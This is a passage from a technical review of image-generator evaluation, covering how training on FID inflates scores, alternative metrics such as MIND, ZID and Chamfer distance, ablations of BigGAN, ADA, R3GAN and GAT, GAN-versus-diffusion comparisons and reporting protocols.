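Those two generators reached their FID scores by training on the Fréchet distance. The method, FD-Loss, comes from *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. It computes the distance between the features of an already trained generator's images and those of real images, then adjusts the generator's weights to reduce that distance. The features can come from Inception alone or from several networks.

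Vashist's group scored two models before and after this treatment with Inception features. The last column is the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features, which were not used in training.

| Model | Runs of the network per image | FID | DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 1 | 1.97 | 111 |
| pMF-H with FD-Loss | 1 | 0.39 | 68 |
| JiT-H | 99 | 1.65 | 80 |
| JiT-H with FD-Loss | 1 | 0.39 | 124 |

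Both models end with the same FID, but by the DINOv2 features, one has improved a lot and the other has become much worse. The second comparison is a hard test of FD-Loss, because the treatment also turned JiT-H from a slow model into a one-step model. Some loss of quality would not be surprising, but FID does not show any.

When Gao's group trained a smaller JiT model on Inception features, the Fréchet distance on those features fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the distance on CLIP features rose by 8.5%. They call this "Fréchet hacking". Their explanation is that any fixed network overlooks some faults, and a generator trained against it long enough will keep the faults it overlooks.

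Their remedy, AdvFD, brings back the idea behind GANs by adding a feature network that trains alongside the generator. The network changes its features to make the Fréchet distance between real and generated images as large as possible, and the generator then reduces it. The network could inflate the distance just by scaling up all its features, so the method first rescales them so that the real images' features have a fixed mean and spread. When Gao's group left this step out, FID rose to 10.69.

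The test of AdvFD measured distances with ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, three networks that had no role in the training. With FD-Loss, the mid-sized model JiT-L had an average distance 5.46 times that of the validation photographs. With AdvFD, it was 3.20 times. The two FIDs were nearly the same, at 0.77 and 0.73. Adding an ordinary GAN discriminator to FD-Loss on a smaller model improved FID from 1.00 to 0.90 but slightly increased the distance on the three networks.

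If a model was trained to lower its FID, a low FID is not evidence that its images are good. The same applies to scores computed from any other network whose features were used in training. The problem is milder for StyleGAN-XL and ProjectedGAN, which were trained on features similar to Inception's but not on FID itself. Choosing a checkpoint or guidance strength by FID also optimises the score, but with far less freedom to exploit what FID fails to measure.

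### MIND

Researchers proposed several repairs to FID and replacements for it in 2026. The Monge Inception Distance (MIND), by Berthet and colleagues, is the closest to FID. It keeps the Inception features but drops the assumption that they follow a bell curve. MIND projects every image's features onto a random direction in feature space, which gives one number per image. It then sorts the numbers for the real and the generated images, pairs them off in order and averages the squared differences. The score is the average over many directions, typically 1,000, times a constant that makes it similar in size to FID.

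Take the earlier example in which the real feature values are −1 and +1, the generator's follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, and FID is 0. Sorting pairs the lower half of the bell curve with −1 and the upper half with +1, and the average squared difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(|z|-1)^2\right] = 2 - 2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.40$$

so MIND detects the difference.

It also needs fewer images than FID and ran over 100 times as fast. With 5,000 images, it reliably separated real photographs from a diffusion model's output, whereas FID needed more than 10,000. Berthet's group ran these tests on a diffusion model at different stages of training, so the results don't show whether any GAN's ranking would change.

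MIND fell less than FID on the 4,096 altered copies, but it still dropped to 31.1% of its starting value. In Chen's tests, it usually missed a slight loss of variety: when the features varied 5% less than they should, MIND detected the loss in 18% of trials and FID in 8%. However, Chen used samples of 200, far below the 5,000 that Berthet's group recommend. A more basic objection is that MIND with Inception features inherits their bias towards ImageNet's classes. The formula works with any network, but MIND was scaled to make its scores comparable with FID, and they would no longer be comparable if the network changed.

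### ZID

Chen's own proposal, ZID, starts from how similar the images within each set are to one another. Let U_real be the total similarity over all pairs of real images and U_gen the total over all pairs of generated ones, with equally many images in each set. The difference U_real − U_gen is negative if the generator has lost variety, because its images resemble one another too much, and positive if it scatters images far from anything real. A weighted sum of the two totals detects a different error, in which each set is tightly clustered but the two clusters are far apart.

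ZID calculates both quantities with three definitions of similarity, which gives six results. It compares each result with the value expected if the labels "real" and "generated" were assigned at random, then combines these comparisons so that one extreme result is enough for a high score. Shuffling the labels several hundred times then shows whether the score could be due to chance.

Chen applied ZID to two GANs, varying only the truncation. For BigGAN-deep, FID was best at a moderate setting of 0.8, while ZID got steadily worse as truncation increased, from 328 to 1,150, and indicated too little variety at every setting. For StyleGAN2-ADA on faces, ZID and FID ranked the settings in the same order. Using ZID instead of FID can change which version of a GAN looks best, but Chen did not use ZID to rank different GANs.

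ZID would be hard to use for that purpose. The score depends on the number of images, and Chen advises comparing scores only when the sample size, features and reference set are all the same, so researchers could not copy ZID scores from one paper's table into another's. The chance test adds little for current generators, because every BigGAN-deep setting failed it, as any imperfect model should with enough images. ZID also treats every departure from the data as an error, even when it comes from moderate truncation, which makes BigGAN's pictures cleaner and, many users would say, better.

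### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues replace FID with two numbers. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{y \in G}\min_{x \in R}\|x-y\| \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R}\min_{y \in G}\|x-y\|$$

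R and G are the features of the real and the generated images, and lower is better for both fidelity and coverage. In the earlier example, the real images are at −1 and +1 and the generator makes only +1. Each generated image coincides with a real one, so fidelity is 0. Half the real images are 2 away from the nearest generated one, so coverage is 1. Swapping the real and generated images makes fidelity 1 and coverage 0, but FID is 2 in both cases.

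Precision and recall also separate the two faults, but they measure only whether an image falls inside a sphere, not how far away it is. Their values depend heavily on the size of the spheres. For one model, precision rose from 0.52 to 0.78 when the spheres reached to the third-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest, while Chamfer-Fidelity went from 10.50 to 11.04.

The benchmark uses DINOv2 features and 100,000 images per model, so its FIDs are somewhat lower than those in earlier tables. The Chamfer scores are multiplied by 100.

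| Model | Type | FID | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 6.67 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.09 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| iMM, 1 step | One-step | 8.11 | 80.5 | 60.0 |
| iMF-B/2 | One-step | 3.17 | 69.6 | 59.0 |
| Drifting-L | One-step | 1.24 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| DiT-XL/2, 50 steps | Diffusion | 3.36 | 62.2 | 54.8 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | Diffusion | 1.92 | 58.0 | 53.9 |

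Both GANs rank lower on fidelity and coverage than on FID. StyleGAN-XL is close to the 250-step DiT on FID but far behind it in fidelity and coverage. It also falls behind iMF-B/2, a one-step model with about half as many parameters and a worse FID. BigGAN drops below iMM, narrowly in fidelity and clearly in coverage. The two GANs keep their order. The benchmark doesn't include GAT or CAT, so it is unknown whether the GANs of 2026 would drop in the same way.

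These results fit what Stein's participants thought of diffusion models, but Vashist's group support their metric with sample pictures rather than human ratings, so some disagreements between metrics remain unresolved. For example, precision and Chamfer-Fidelity are both meant to measure how realistic images are, but in the same benchmark BigGAN scores higher than StyleGAN-XL on precision (0.12 to 0.08) and lower on Chamfer-Fidelity.

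Chamfer-Fidelity also doesn't protect against copying. A generator that returned photographs from the reference set would score exactly 0, which is impossible without copying. The measure favours typical images, because an unusual image has no close neighbours in the reference set, however realistic it is. With Inception features, 10,000 images from the one-step model iMF-XL/2 had a fidelity of 10.50, slightly better than the 10.59 of 10,000 real photographs.

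Coverage depends on the number of images. For real photographs it improved from 10.57 to 9.56 when the set grew from 10,000 to 50,000. Vashist and colleagues count this in its favour, because a larger set covers the data more densely. But it also means that Coverage scores, like FID scores, are comparable only if they come from the same number of images.

### Giving up recognition features

All of these metrics can use a different recognition network, but Jia and colleagues argue that recognition is the wrong basis. A network that has to name a dog in any light learns to ignore blur, texture and sharpness, which are what people notice in a bad picture. They instead use a tokenizer, a network that compresses an image into 128 symbols from a vocabulary of 4,096. It can't discard the texture because it must be able to rebuild the picture from those symbols.

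Their metric counts how often each symbol, and each pair of neighbouring symbols, occurs in the real and the generated images, then measures the distance between the two sets of frequencies. They checked it against several collections of human ratings, one of which includes GAN images, and report that their token-based scores agree with people better than earlier metrics do. But like FID, the metric compares totals over the whole set, so a generator that returned the training photographs would get a perfect score.

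## How much of the improvement comes from the architecture?

Architecture explains only part of the improvement in GAN scores. Larger models and batches, data augmentation and pretrained networks have often lowered FID at least as much. In BigGAN's step-by-step tests, a bigger batch and wider layers account for more than half of the improvement, while changes to the network's layout account for less than a tenth. R3GAN's modern layers cut FID from 11.65 to 7.05 in short training runs, but StyleGAN2's older design reached 7.52 in runs of the same length.

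### What an ablation can attribute

A network's architecture is its layers and the way they connect. Models in a comparison table usually differ in much more than architecture, as BigGAN and GAT-XL/2 do in the ImageNet table. Because these tables list models by name, readers can mistake the gap between two scores for the effect of a better architecture.

| | BigGAN | GAT-XL/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Convolutional, with attention | Transformer |
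| Loss | Judges each image separately | Compares a real image with a generated one |
| Control on the discriminator | Spectral normalisation | Gradient penalties |
| Parameters in generator | 112 million | 602 million |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 512 |
| Output of the generator | Pixels | A compressed grid for a pretrained decoder |
| Other pretrained networks | None | DINOv2, during training |
| FID | 6.95 | 2.18 |

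The parameter count and FID given for BigGAN are from BigGAN-deep. All these differences, along with training length and tuning, contribute to the 4.77-point gap.

To separate such effects, researchers run an ablation, changing one component at a time and keeping everything else fixed. The changed component then accounts for the difference between two runs, at least for that network, dataset and training length. Most ablations add changes cumulatively, so ten changes need 11 runs, whereas testing every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But when changes are cumulative, a component's apparent contribution depends on when it is added.

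Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN at two widths, with and without a group of three smaller changes, and published all four scores.

| | Without the three changes | With the three changes | Gain from the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow layers | 12.39 | 10.48 | 1.91 |
| Layers 50% wider | 9.54 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Gain from width | 2.85 | 1.97 | |

Either order lowers FID from 12.39 to 8.51, a total of 3.88 points. If width comes first, it gets credit for 73% of that, and if it comes last, for 51%. The two answers would agree only if

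$$F_{\text{neither}} - F_{\text{width}} - F_{\text{changes}} + F_{\text{both}} = 0$$

where F is the FID with the components named. Here the sum is 12.39 − 9.54 − 10.48 + 8.51 = 0.88, so 0.88 points belong to neither component alone. These figures are rough, because the runs collapsed at different times and the 12.39 comes from a single run.

### BigGAN's gains from scale

The full ablation starts from the published score of SAGAN, the earlier GAN with attention layers, on ImageNet at 128 pixels.

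| Change | FID before | FID after | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 512 instead of 256, plus new training settings | 18.65 | 15.30 | 33% |
| Batch of 2,048 | 15.30 | 12.39 | 29% |
| Layers 50% wider | 12.39 | 9.54 | 28% |
| One class embedding shared by all layers | 9.54 | 9.18 | 4% |
| Random inputs fed directly to several layers | 9.18 | 8.73 | 4% |
| Orthogonal regularisation | 8.73 | 8.51 | 2% |

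The first row doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because Brock's group also halved the learning rates, took two discriminator steps per generator step, averaged the generator's weights and initialised both networks differently. The next two rows are cleaner tests, and together make up 57% of the improvement. The group suspects that bigger batches help because each one covers more kinds of image. Widening the layers roughly doubled the number of parameters, from 81.5 to 173.5 million.

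The shared embedding and the direct inputs are the only changes to the layout of the network, and together they improved FID by 0.81 points. They are worth more than that gain suggests because they also sped up training. The group reports that the shared embedding increased training speed, measured by the number of steps needed to reach a given score, by 37%, and that the direct inputs added another 18%.

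Doubling the number of layers in BigGAN brought no improvement at first. Deeper networks worked only with the redesigned blocks of BigGAN-deep. Part of the benefit of a better architecture may therefore be that it can be scaled up.

### Adaptive augmentation

Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) keeps the discriminator from memorising a small dataset. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), which introduced ADA, says it requires no change to the loss or the networks. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), ADA passes every image, real or generated, through 18 possible transformations before it reaches the discriminator. A probability p sets how often the transformations apply, and ADA adjusts p according to how much the discriminator is overfitting.

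The danger is that the generator learns to produce altered images. It can avoid this as long as the transformations don't erase the difference between the original distributions. For example, suppose the pipeline turns images upside down with probability p, and a share u of the generator's faces are upright. After the pipeline, the upright share is

$$u(1-p) + (1-u)p = p + u(1-2p)$$

Suppose all real faces are upright, and every image, real or generated, has a 30% chance of being turned upside down before the discriminator sees it. The discriminator then sees 70% of the real faces upright, and the generator can match that share only if all its faces are upright. If the chance is 50%, the discriminator sees half the faces upright whatever the generator produces, so it would not notice if the generator made upside-down faces.

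The first three rows below come from *A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022), which collected scores from the original papers. The last row gives the published scores on all of CIFAR-10.

| Training images | FID of StyleGAN2 | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 FFHQ portraits | 100.16 | 21.29 |
| 5,000 FFHQ portraits | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 36.02 | 6.72 |
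| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.96 | 2.42 |

In the first three rows, augmentation cut FID by about four fifths. The FID of 2.42 on the full CIFAR-10 was a record at the time, down from the previous best of 5.59.

The published drop in FID from 6.96 to 2.42 probably overstates what ADA contributed. When Kang and colleagues retrained both versions in their shared library, ADA lowered FID from 3.69 to 2.31, an improvement of 1.38 points instead of 4.54. Most of the difference comes from the version without ADA, which did much better after retraining. Settings tuned for CIFAR-10 may also have helped the original ADA model. Even the smaller improvement is about three times the 0.47 points that separate BigGAN from StyleGAN2 in the same library, so on this dataset augmentation mattered more than the choice between those two designs.

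With plenty of data, the benefit of ADA is hard to find. On the full set of 70,000 portraits at 256 pixels, StyleGAN2 with ADA has a published FID of 4.30, and Nowinowski and Krawiec got 4.00 when they reran it. The score usually listed for StyleGAN2 without ADA is 3.78.

### R3GAN's roadmap

Huang and colleagues suspected that StyleGAN2's special features mainly compensated for an outdated network. They removed those features, then rebuilt the model in steps, training each version on FFHQ at 256 pixels until its discriminator had processed 5 million real images.

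| Version | FID | Parameters in generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.516 | 24.8 million |
| Special features removed | 12.46 | 18.9 million |
| New loss | 11.65 | 18.9 million |
| Residual blocks | 9.95 | 23.4 million |
| Grouped convolutions | 7.507 | 23.2 million |
| Inverted bottlenecks (R3GAN) | 7.045 | 23.1 million |

Huang's group removed ten features at once for the second row. Some belong to the architecture, such as the small network that turns the random inputs into a "style" for every layer. Others are training techniques, such as giving the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary. The group also had to lower the learning rate to a fiftieth of its former value, so the rise of 4.94 points has several causes.

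The new loss is relativistic, meaning that it scores a real image x and a generated image G(z) as a pair. With D now allowed to output any number, the discriminator minimises

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(D(x) - D(G(z)))}\right)$$

and the generator pushes the other way. Under the ordinary loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake, even if they look alike. Under the relativistic loss, each generated image has to compete with a particular real one, which discourages mode dropping.

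The loss also includes penalties on the discriminator's slope, (γ/2)·E‖∇D‖², for both real and generated images. A toy case shows why they help. Let every real data point be 0, let the generator always output θ, and let D(x) = ψx. Without a penalty, gradient descent moves θ at a rate of ψs and ψ at a rate of −θs, where s is a positive number. A penalty adds −γψ to the second rate, so

$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dt}\left(\theta^2 + \psi^2\right) = \theta\psi s - \psi\theta s - \gamma\psi^2 = -\gamma\psi^2$$

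When γ = 0, training circles the solution at (0, 0) at a constant distance, and when γ is positive, it spirals inwards.

The last three steps changed the networks. A residual block adds its result to its input, so signals pass easily through many layers. A grouped convolution connects each filter to only some of the channels, which requires fewer parameters and let the researchers use wider layers. An inverted bottleneck makes the inside of each block wider than its ends.

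The new networks account for 4.6 of the 5.4 points gained over the stripped model, or 85%, and the loss accounts for the other 0.8. A little of the networks' gain may come from size, since the generator grew by 24% when the residual blocks were added. The whole redesign gained only 0.47 points over StyleGAN2. The roadmap is therefore good evidence that modern layers can replace StyleGAN2's features, but much weaker evidence that they are better.

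Chance could explain most of that 0.47 gap. Hyun and colleagues ran their smallest GAT model with four different seeds, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 3.5% of their mean. If R3GAN and StyleGAN2 scores vary as much, the gap is about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the difference between single runs of the two models. The models may also differ in computation despite their equal parameter counts, since Huang's group describe R3GAN as roughly three times as deep as StyleGAN2 and 1.5 to 3 times as wide.

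The order of the steps matters here too. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss allowed them to modernise the networks, but the roadmap contains no run with the new networks and the old loss. Their best evidence is a separate test on Stacked MNIST, which combines three digits per image to make 1,000 kinds of picture. They trained a small residual network with every combination of two losses and two penalty schemes.

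| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Training failed | 693 kinds produced |
| Relativistic | Training failed | All 1,000 kinds produced |

In this test, training failed without the second penalty, and the relativistic loss added the missing 307 kinds. So a change that improves the score by less than a point in one ablation can be essential or harmful with another network. When Brock's group added the penalty on real images to BigGAN, training became stable, but at the recommended strength the Inception Score fell by 45%.

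### R3GAN after full training

The published comparison uses much longer runs, in which R3GAN scores 2.75 and StyleGAN2 scores 3.78, so R3GAN's lead grows from 6% to 27%. R3GAN also has better recall, at 0.49 against 0.43. The new architecture may gain more from long training, but Huang's group changed several other things too.

The group trained the final R3GAN model on 200 million images, 40 times as many as in the roadmap. They tuned its hyperparameters and gradually changed the learning rate, the penalty strength and other settings during training. They also added augmentation, including cutout, which blanks out part of an image. They report that cutout worked particularly well with R3GAN but seemed to do little for StyleGAN2, so part of R3GAN's lead may depend on an augmentation that suits it.

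The comparison doesn't include a StyleGAN2 trained with the same schedule and augmentation as R3GAN. It is also unclear whether both models trained on images prepared the same way. Parmar and colleagues found that the choice of filter for shrinking FFHQ images before training can change StyleGAN2's FID by about as much as R3GAN's lead of 1.03. R3GAN's FID of 2.75 shows that a GAN can score very well without StyleGAN2's special features, but not how much of the lead comes from R3GAN's architecture.

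### GAT's gains from size

Hyun and colleagues kept the design of GAT fixed and varied its size. They trained all four models below for 20 epochs on ImageNet at 256 pixels.

| Model | Channels per layer | Layers | Parameters in generator | Learning rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 384 | 12 | 29 million | 0.0004 | 15.24 |
| GAT-B | 768 | 12 | 117 million | 0.0002 | 9.53 |
| GAT-L | 1,024 | 24 | 409 million | 0.00015 | 4.60 |
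| GAT-XL | 1,152 | 28 | 602 million | 0.000133 | 4.02 |

Enlarging the generator and discriminator together lowered FID by 11.2 points through size alone. When Hyun's group enlarged the two networks separately, a bigger discriminator helped more than a bigger generator. Comparison tables usually list only the generator's parameter count, so they don't show how much the discriminator grew.

The group derived its rule, a learning rate inversely proportional to width, from a single layer. Suppose the layer computes w·x from C inputs, each with a variance of about 1. If g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, a training step with learning rate η changes w by −ηgx, and the output for the same x changes by

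$$-\eta g\,\|x\|^2 \approx -\eta g C$$

Doubling the width, as from GAT-S to GAT-B, therefore calls for half the learning rate.

To test the rule, the group swapped the learning rates of the two smaller models. The FIDs from this test use only 5,000 images, so they are higher than those above.

| Learning rate | FID of GAT-S | FID of GAT-B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 22.08 | 56.72 |
| 0.0002 | 26.41 | 15.61 |

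The larger model looks far worse than the smaller one at a learning rate of 0.0004 and far better at 0.0002. An ablation normally keeps everything else fixed, so the result here would have depended on which learning rate was used. A fair test of size has to let the learning rate change with the size.

Longer training then lowered GAT-XL's score from 4.02 to 2.96 after 40 epochs and to 2.18 after 60. The group also raised the gradient penalty's strength from 0.1 to 10 for the final 20 epochs, so the last gain isn't due to longer training alone.

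### The pretrained parts of GAT

GAT relies on two pretrained networks, the image autoencoder and DINOv2. During training, an extra loss term pushes the discriminator's features for real images towards DINOv2's features for the same images. DINOv2 therefore influences the generator only indirectly, through the discriminator.

BigGAN had neither. StyleGAN-XL used a different pretrained network in its discriminator, and Lin and colleagues count GigaGAN among the GANs that rely on frozen feature networks. StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN both generate pixels directly.

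Hyun's group measured what the alignment with DINOv2 contributes, again with FID on 5,000 images.

| Model | Epochs | FID without DINOv2 | FID with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 10 | 51.43 | 30.09 |
| GAT-S | 20 | 38.99 | 22.08 |
| GAT-B | 10 | 35.67 | 23.07 |

After 10 epochs, the small model with DINOv2 beats the model four times its size without DINOv2. The effect is much larger than the variation between seeds. The group published no such test for GAT-XL. If alignment reduced its FID by the same proportion as GAT-B's, the score without DINOv2 would be about 3.4, close to GigaGAN's 3.45. But the benefit could shrink in a larger model that trains for longer.

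GAT-XL also improves on StyleGAN-XL when the Fréchet distance is computed on CLIP features instead of Inception features, with 1.86 against 2.62. It was already ahead on that measure after 40 epochs, with 2.21, when its ordinary FID was still worse than StyleGAN-XL's.

The autoencoder's contribution is harder to isolate, because the group didn't train GAT on pixels. But when they replaced the autoencoder with a newer one that stores 16 numbers per position instead of four, the FID of GAT-L after 20 epochs fell from 4.60 to 3.73. This gain of 0.87 required no new idea about GANs, and it is larger than the 0.58 gained by moving to GAT-XL.

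Lin and colleagues' adversarial flow model provides a partial check, since it uses a similar autoencoder but not DINOv2. It scored 2.38, so a GAN can come close to GAT's score without DINOv2. However, that result used guidance from a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. With augmentation but no classifier, the model scored 3.86.

### GANs and diffusion models of the same size

Comparisons between GANs and diffusion models have the same problem, because the diffusion models are often larger and train for longer. *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?*, by Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues, removes most of these differences for super-resolution, the task of enlarging a picture and restoring its detail. They trained almost the same network as a GAN, with 614 million parameters, and as a diffusion model, with 631 million. Both used the same 17 million images and batch size.

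Kuznedelev's group asked people to compare successive checkpoints of each model and stopped training when three comparisons in a row showed no improvement, so the two models trained for different numbers of steps. People then compared the finished models on 244 pictures. The win rate below counts a draw as half a win.

| Input | Win rate of the GAN | LPIPS of the GAN | LPIPS of the diffusion model |
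|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken pictures | 91% | 0.208 | 0.253 |
| Shrunken and damaged pictures | 66% | 0.427 | 0.502 |

LPIPS compares a neural network's features for the restored picture with those for the original, and lower is better. Another automatic score, CLIP-IQA, doesn't show clearly which model ranks higher. The paper gives the GAN 0.826 in one table and 0.706 in another, and the diffusion model's 0.719 falls between them.

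The abstract describes the computing budgets as matched, but the appendix reports about three days of training for the GAN and a month for the diffusion model on the same hardware. This strengthens the result, because the GAN won with less computation. The GAN also generated pictures faster, at 0.24 seconds each compared with 3.20 seconds for the diffusion model, which ran 13 steps.

The result may not carry over to generating images from scratch. In super-resolution, the small input picture fixes most of the content, so a GAN has less opportunity to drop modes. Kuznedelev's group expect that mode collapse could be a problem where users want varied outputs. On damaged pictures, people preferred two other systems, SUPIR and DiffBIR, to the GAN about 70% of the time. Those systems build on large pretrained diffusion models, so pretraining can matter more than how a model is trained for the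 task.

*SupResDiffGAN a new approach for the Super-Resolution task* (2025) instead matches seven methods by training length, giving each 330,000 steps with batches of eight images. The GANs had the best LPIPS on every dataset. The paper attributes the diffusion models' weaker results, compared with those originally reported, to the similar model sizes. Short training is another likely reason, since equal steps favour methods that learn faster. Each run processed 2.6 million images, while the diffusion model of Kuznedelev's group needed about 317 million crops to converge.

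Hyun and colleagues trained GAT-B and the diffusion model DiT-B on FFHQ at 256 pixels, with generators of equal size and 25 million images each. GAT-B had the better FID, 9.74 against 10.49 for DiT-B. But GAT takes about five times as long to process the same number of images, mainly because of its discriminator. With equal computing time, DiT-B could have trained on several times as many images, which might well have reversed the order.

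Lin and colleagues compare three one-step models on ImageNet while keeping the architecture nearly constant. All three use the same kind of compressed images and almost identical transformers, with about 675 million parameters.

| Model | Training method | Epochs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow-XL/2 | Learns to shortcut the path of a flow model | 240 | 3.43 |
| AlphaFlow-XL/2 | Refined version of the same approach | 240 | 2.81 |
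| Adversarial flow, XL/2 | Trains against a discriminator | 125 | 2.38 |

The generators have practically the same architecture, but their FID differs by more than a point. The loss doesn't explain the whole difference either, because the adversarial model used more training compute than AlphaFlow and a different kind of guidance. This transformer also wouldn't have worked with just any GAN loss, since training failed without the penalty on the distance between input and output.

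## What should a comparison of GANs report?

A comparison of GANs should show whether a lower score is due to one trained network, the method behind it, or a single component of that method. It should therefore report how the team computed the score, how much the score varies between training runs, and how many settings the team tried for each method. Three published protocols each cover part of this. Following all three takes a lot of compute for large models, but several of the most useful checks require no training. A team that can't run the rest can still make a narrower claim.

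### Three questions that need different experiments

Finding out which released model makes the best images doesn't require retraining, because a network that makes better images is still better if it came from a lucky training run. The comparison should use the same reference photographs, number of generated images, file format, resizing code and scoring networks for every model. Each model can keep the sampling settings its developers recommend, because a user would keep them too, but the comparison must state them. For GANs, these include truncation and the source of the normalisation statistics. The comparison should also report the spread between samples, the time per image and more than one metric.

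Researchers about to train their own model want to know which method gives the best result for a given budget, so a comparison for them should give each method the same training data, computing power and number of tuning trials. Counting training images isn't enough, because some methods take longer per image. Nowinowski and Krawiec report that, with their addition, ProjectedGAN needed about 32% as many training images to reach the baseline's FID on faces. But each image took 51% longer to process, so training took about 48% as long (0.32 × 1.51).

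A comparison of GANs should report the best score for each number of trials, the ranges searched, the spread between retrained runs and the number of failed runs. Lucic and colleagues add that the right summary depends on the purpose. The best score suits someone claiming a record, the average suits a user who wants a method that usually works, and the worst score suits a user who must avoid a failure.

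To find out which component causes a gain, researchers need an ablation that trains the model with and without the component, using several seeds for each version. Both versions should get the same data and compute, and both need tuning if the component changes which settings work well. The report should list every other change made to the baseline. For example, *UCD* (2025) tests a discriminator that doesn't receive the class label. It started from R3GAN on ImageNet at 64 pixels, tuned settings such as the learning rate, changed how the model represents class labels, added a classifier and replaced the loss. It then used this improved R3GAN as its main baseline, because a gain over the original R3GAN would have included the effects of all those changes as well as the effect of the new discriminator.

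### What three published protocols cover

Kang and colleagues proposed six evaluation rules, mostly about scoring. Lucic's group proposed reporting scores as a function of the tuning budget, and Dufour and colleagues proposed error bars over training seeds.

| Item | Kang and colleagues | Lucic and colleagues | Dufour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image files | Lossless PNG with correct rounding | No rule | No rule |
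| Resizing | A filter that suits the scoring network, for real and generated images | No rule | No rule |
| Reference photographs | State the dataset, split and number | No rule | No rule |
| Metrics | A Fréchet distance plus measures of fidelity and diversity | FID, with precision and recall as a complement | FID |
| Sampling settings | Standing statistics for batch normalisation | No rule | Best guidance strength for each model, with the tolerance of the search |
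| Software | State the versions | No rule | No rule |
| Tuning | No rule | Best FID for each number of trials | Tune on the same version of FID as the final score |
| Training seeds | No rule | Mean and spread over retrained runs | Error bar over several training runs |
| Small gaps | No rule | No rule | Undecided if within the noise |

The protocols rarely conflict, because they deal with different sources of error. Following all six of Kang's rules doesn't prevent a team from reporting only the best of 20 training runs, and averaging over 20 runs doesn't correct the error from shrinking every image with a faulty filter.

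None of the protocols has a rule for the number of generated images, the truncation setting or how to pick the checkpoint, although all three affect GAN scores. Kang's fifth rule covers only the number of reference images.

Dufour's group find the best guidance strength with golden-section search. The search scores two strengths inside the current range, discards the end nearer the worse one and repeats. This takes about 14 evaluations for each pair of training and sampling seeds. An error of 0.05 in the strength changes FID about as much as drawing new samples does, so they want the tolerance stated. GANs rarely use guidance, but the same search could set truncation if FID has a single lowest point over the range.

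Their rule puts the smallest gap that N training runs can detect at 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. This treats the other model's score as exact. If both scores are averages of N runs, the threshold should be √2 times as large, which raises it from about 0.25 to 0.35 FID in their example with five runs.

### A benchmark with matched settings

One-step and multi-step generators are hard to compare because papers run them with different numbers of steps and different guidance strengths. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), from the Harvard AI and Robotics Lab, scores eight public models, none of them a GAN, with one pipeline against ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Where a model allowed it, the lab tested it with both one step and 25, and with both its own guidance strength and a common strength of 7. These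 are the FIDs of five of the models.

| Model | Designed for | 1 step, own guidance | 25 steps, own guidance | 25 steps, guidance of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMF | One step | 3.85 | 5.62 | 6.20 |
| SoFlow | One step | 3.97 | 11.56 | Not possible |
| MeanFlow | One step | 10.00 | 7.74 | 25.12 |
| RAE | Many steps | 302.76 | 2.61 | 11.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Many steps, from text | 186.03 | 20.14 | 20.81 |

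With one step, iMF has the lowest FID, but with 25 steps and each model's own guidance, RAE has the lowest. At a common guidance strength of 7, iMF is ahead of RAE again, but this comparison is unfair because 7 is close to iMF's own setting of 6 and far from RAE's 1.42. Training GANs with shared hyperparameters similarly favours the models those hyperparameters happen to suit.

Another cause of MeanFlow's poor position is that the group used a small version, MeanFlow-B/4, because it was the largest one publicly available. The larger XL/2 version has a published FID of 3.43.

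Rescoring also changed the order. iMF had the best published FID, 1.70, ahead of SiT at 2.15 and RAE at 2.16. In the Harvard pipeline, with settings close to the original ones, RAE came first at 2.86, followed by SiT at 3.83 and iMF at 3.85. The group attributes the differences to random seeds, hardware and the reference set, which in some of the original papers may have been training photographs instead of validation ones.

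The group also built a new reference set, reLAIONet, with 25,252 web photographs from 757 ImageNet classes, which 12 reviewers checked by hand. Against these photographs, RAE's FID rose from 2.61 to 10.79, and the group concluded that RAE had overfitted to ImageNet. That conclusion needs real ImageNet photographs as a control, because they differ from web photographs and would also score worse against reLAIONet, but the group's tables list only generators. The smaller reference set also raises FID.

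FID also often conflicted with two other scores. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and PickScore predicts which images people prefer. Both improved with more steps in every model whose number of steps the group could vary, even when FID got worse.

To combine these measures, the group divided FID by the square of the CLIP score or of PickScore. The correction is too weak to change many rankings. Stable Diffusion's CLIP score is 0.321 and RAE's is 0.303, so dividing by the squared scores shifts their comparison by only 12%, while their FIDs differ almost eightfold. RAE still scores far better, although the group judged Stable Diffusion's pictures more coherent.

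The results apply to GANs only indirectly. GANs have no step count to match, and an unconditional face generator has no class names to use in a CLIP score. But GAN researchers could use the same scoring code for every model, add a second reference set, and report results at each model's own truncation setting and at a common one.

### A lead of 0.1 FID, checked step by step

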